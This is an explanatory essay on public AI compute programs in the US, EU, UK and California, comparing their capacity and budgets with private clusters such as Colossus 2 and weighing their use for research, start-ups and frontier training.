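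Public compute could keep academic research going, give start-ups a second source of chips, or compete with the largest cloud companies for frontier training. These aims differ enormously in cost. A few hundred accelerators can support a lot of university research, while a frontier developer may want hundreds of thousands to train one model.

### The main programs in late 2026

| Program | Chips | Public money | Who can use it |
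|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | No single total; it draws on existing machines such as DeltaAI, with 608 | A 2023 task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, which Congress appears not to have provided | US researchers and teachers, by application; small companies need a federal grant |
| EU AI factories | 19 sites; the largest machine, JUPITER, has 23,536 | About €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, including other supercomputers | Researchers, start-ups and smaller firms, by application |
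| EU gigafactories (planned) | At least 100,000 at each of up to seven sites | About €10 billion, with only about €1 billion committed | None yet |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 in its main machine, Isambard-AI | £225 million for Isambard-AI | UK researchers and smaller firms, by application |
| CalCompute | None | Apparently none yet | None yet |

The chip counts for existing machines come from State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which tracks Nvidia chips.

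NAIRR mostly matches researchers with machines that universities, federal agencies and companies already run. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began it as a pilot in 2024. It has since supported more than 800 projects, with help from more than 25 companies and nonprofits, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). The supercomputing centers in San Diego and Texas will now run NAIRR together. The NSF is also launching a $100 million program of state and regional hubs, starting with ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

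The European Commission opened bidding for the gigafactories on July 30, 2026. It hopes €10 billion from the EU and its member states will attract another €20 billion from investors (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). If public users got computing time in proportion to the public share of the funding, they would have about 33,000 chips at each site, and the investors could rent out the rest.

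California revived its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. Under the law, a consortium is to design the cluster and report by January 1, 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work.

### How far behind the public machines are

The largest private cluster is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis. It had 550,000 accelerators in September 2026, according to an Elon Musk post cited in the State of AI Report. By late November, Epoch AI put its computing power at 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

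Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, appears to have more accelerators than any other machine that a government opens to outside researchers. Each of its 63,744 Intel chips has a lower rated speed than an H100. El Capitan in California has 44,544 accelerators, but the government uses it mainly for nuclear weapons research.

| Public machine | Accelerators | Colossus 2's lead in chips | Colossus 2's lead in computing power |
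|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 63,744 | 9 to 1 | At least 23 to 1 |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 23 to 1 | 63 to 1 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 101 to 1 | 271 to 1 |

The gap between public and private compute may well widen. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Argonne's Solstice, which is still at the planning stage, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips and would cut Colossus 2's lead in chips to less than 6 to 1 if Colossus 2 stopped growing. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects further growth in Memphis early next year.

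### What present budgets could buy

Supporting academic research is the easiest aim to meet, because many useful experiments need only a few chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) shows how to train a language model with a billion parameters on 4 accelerators in 18 days. The model's original developers had used 64 accelerators for three days. A center with a few hundred accelerators could run dozens of such projects at once.

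Research on the largest models is harder to support. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models. The NSF's hubs won't change this by themselves. Colossus 2 had cost about $81,000 per chip by August, including the buildings. At that price, $10 million would give each hub about 120 chips. State governments and universities may add more.

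Public compute in Europe could give start-ups an alternative to the cloud companies, at least for developing a product. The EU's AI factories offer start-ups free grants of up to 50,000 chip-hours through a quick application, or more through a fuller one. Fifty thousand chip-hours would run about 68 accelerators for a month and is worth $100,000 at $2 an hour. Some companies have received much more, including Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company that won 2 million chip-hours on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI and trained a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. If the JUPITER supercomputer gave a fifth of its time to start-ups, it could support about twenty projects a year that each use as much compute as Tilde's.

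Grants of public compute are generally for research and development. A start-up that succeeds still has to rent chips to serve its customers, probably from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. If licensing had reduced the number of these companies, the grant would only have postponed the problem.

No current public compute budget could create a rival for frontier training. JUPITER could perform 10^26 operations in about four months at 40% utilization if no one else used it. That would reach the threshold in the American bills, but the largest developers can now go far beyond it. JUPITER would need more than 15 years to match a 90-day run on all of Colossus 2.

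The gigafactories would come closer to the scale of private clusters. A site with 100,000 chips like those in Colossus 2 would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that, if trends held, the largest training run might use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s within two years, ten times what such a site would have. Later chips will be faster, but private clusters will have them too.

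The European budget may also be too small for the plan. €30 billion for 700,000 chips is about €43,000 each, roughly half the cost per chip in Memphis. The Commission could find a cheaper design, raise more private money, or build fewer sites.

American plans face a similar limit. The government pledged $5 billion in July for AI in scientific research, while overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Even if all $5 billion went into a single cluster at the Memphis price, it would buy about 61,000 chips.

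### How much capacity would restore the balance?

Giving a university 500 accelerators may be an excellent use of money, but it does almost nothing to the hyperscalers' share of frontier compute.

To see what a real offset would take, suppose a license raised the hyperscalers' share of all AI compute from 60% to 65%. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the hyperscalers would hold 13 million. Governments would have to add about 1.7 million to bring them back to 60%:

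13 million ÷ (20 million + 1.7 million) ≈ 60%

All seven gigafactories together would have about that much capacity with today's chips. At the Memphis price, it would cost about $54 billion. The true figure is higher because the world total has grown since 2025. The public capacity would also have to be suitable for frontier work to offset a loss in that work.

This calculation assumes that chip makers can produce the extra chips. If they are already making as many as they can, a public order takes chips from another buyer. Governments would need only 1 million H100-equivalents if all of them came from the hyperscalers' orders. If all of them came from the neoclouds' orders, the hyperscalers' share would stay at 65%, however much governments spent. Nvidia's decisions about which buyers to supply first could therefore matter as much as the size of the public budget.

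Chips are scarce enough for this to be a practical concern. November's TOP500 list of supercomputers had the fewest new systems in its 33-year history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centers taking the new hardware.

### Public money for private clouds

The AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society objected in 2021 to plans for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), arguing that a public program reliant on the largest technology companies would strengthen those companies. Some of what they feared has happened in the NAIRR pilot, to which Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure cloud credits and Amazon and Google also contributed.

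Credits on that scale are far too small to affect Microsoft's market share directly. They might affect it indirectly, because a laboratory that builds its software around Azure may keep paying for it after the credits run out. Students also take the habit of using Azure to their next employer. But a researcher with no chips is better off with Azure credits than with nothing, and NAIRR could require that projects be able to move to another provider.

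Large companies are also involved in the government's own supercomputers. The Energy Department and the chip designer AMD are building two in a $1 billion deal, and Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that the first, Lux, has entered the list at number 14. Officials announcing the deal in 2025 said that the companies would provide the machines and that both sides would share the computing time. Oracle is a partner in Lux and Solstice. Such deals make public money go further, but some of the capacity belongs to the companies that public compute was meant to counterbalance.

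Supporters of public compute can reply that governments choose whom they pay. South Korea has bought accelerators and had domestic companies run them. By October 2026, according to State of AI Report, NHN Cloud was operating 6,120 of these accelerators and Kakao 2,040. Neither company is a hyperscaler, and both are gaining experience with large AI clusters.

A government could do the same with rented capacity. A three-year order for 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each would be worth about $525 million, slightly more than the chips would cost at $50,000 each. With that contract, a regional provider could probably borrow the money to buy them. The provider would also have a first customer to cite when selling to others, which newcomers often lack.

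For CoreWeave, the same order would add only 0.4% to its backlog. Public purchasing is therefore much better suited to helping regional providers and young neoclouds than to changing who trains OpenAI's next model. It could also go wrong if officials overpaid a well-connected local company or wrote security requirements that only Amazon and Microsoft already meet.

### The case for owning the chips

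*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Pascal and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that the American government should build its own AI capacity instead of relying on contractors. Public ownership gives researchers more certainty of access, because a private operator can rent its chips to a higher bidder when a contract ends.

Running a large cluster would also teach officials what security measures cost and which ones work. A regulator could then rely less on the hyperscalers' advice when writing license conditions. The public cluster could be smaller than Colossus 2 and still provide this benefit, as long as the regulator talked to the people who run it.

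Public capacity could also restrain prices, but only if customers could count on getting it. A start-up that might win a grant of computing time next spring can't use that possibility to bargain with Amazon today. A public operator that sold time to anyone at a published price would be a more credible alternative, though it would need enough chips to avoid a long waiting list.

### Licenses, committees and old chips

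The public sites might need licenses themselves. A licensing requirement set at the 2024 Senate bill's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would exempt today's public machines but apply to the ones meant to compete at the frontier. JUPITER's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about a quarter of that threshold, and Aurora's is roughly half. A gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s would reach 2.5 times the threshold.

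Lawmakers could exempt government sites from licensing, but model weights stolen from a government site would be as dangerous as those stolen from a private one. If public sites did need licenses, the regulator would have to judge another part of its own government, perhaps under pressure to let the site open on time.

Slow allocation is especially a problem for start-ups. The program that allots most of the time on Aurora has held one competition a year, with applications due in June for work that begins in January. A company could lose its market in those six months. The EU's AI factories aim to answer small requests within days, which is possible partly because the grants are small. A grant of 20,000 accelerators for three months justifies a longer review.

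Construction can also be slow. Barcelona's supercomputing center planned to install 1,920 newer chips in the first half of 2026, but by October there was no confirmation that it had, according to State of AI Report. Europe's second supercomputer in the class of JUPITER, the world's fifth-fastest, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

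Chips become outdated quickly, but legislatures often pay for a new machine once and then wait years to pay for the next. JUPITER only opened fully in 2025, and each accelerator in Colossus 2 is already about 2.5 times as fast as one of JUPITER's. To replace 100,000 accelerators every five years, a government would have to buy 20,000 a year. At $50,000 each, that would cost $1 billion a year before electricity and staff.

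Older chips remain useful for teaching and most academic experiments, so aging hardware does less harm to university research than to a frontier program. A government could also rent chips and let the operator replace them, though it would lose the certainty of owning them.

### What access has changed

The best direct evidence is about universities, and it predates the current AI boom. *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output* (Apon et al., 2015) compared American universities that had their own large computers with universities that didn't. It found that local machines made departments more efficient at producing research in chemistry, civil engineering and physics, but not in computer science. Computer scientists now depend on accelerators far more than they did then, so the result might be different today. Universities that can afford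 a large computer may also have other advantages.

The evidence on start-ups is mostly individual success stories. Tilde trained its model on a public supercomputer, but nobody knows whether it would otherwise have paid a hyperscaler, trained a smaller model or given up. No study appears to have measured how NAIRR or the AI factories changed what their users produced, or whether start-ups that received public computing time later bought less from the hyperscalers.

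Public compute programs could measure their effect fairly cheaply. Reviewers score applications and reject some that are nearly as good as the ones they accept. A researcher could follow both groups for three years and compare their papers, their products and the companies they rented chips from.
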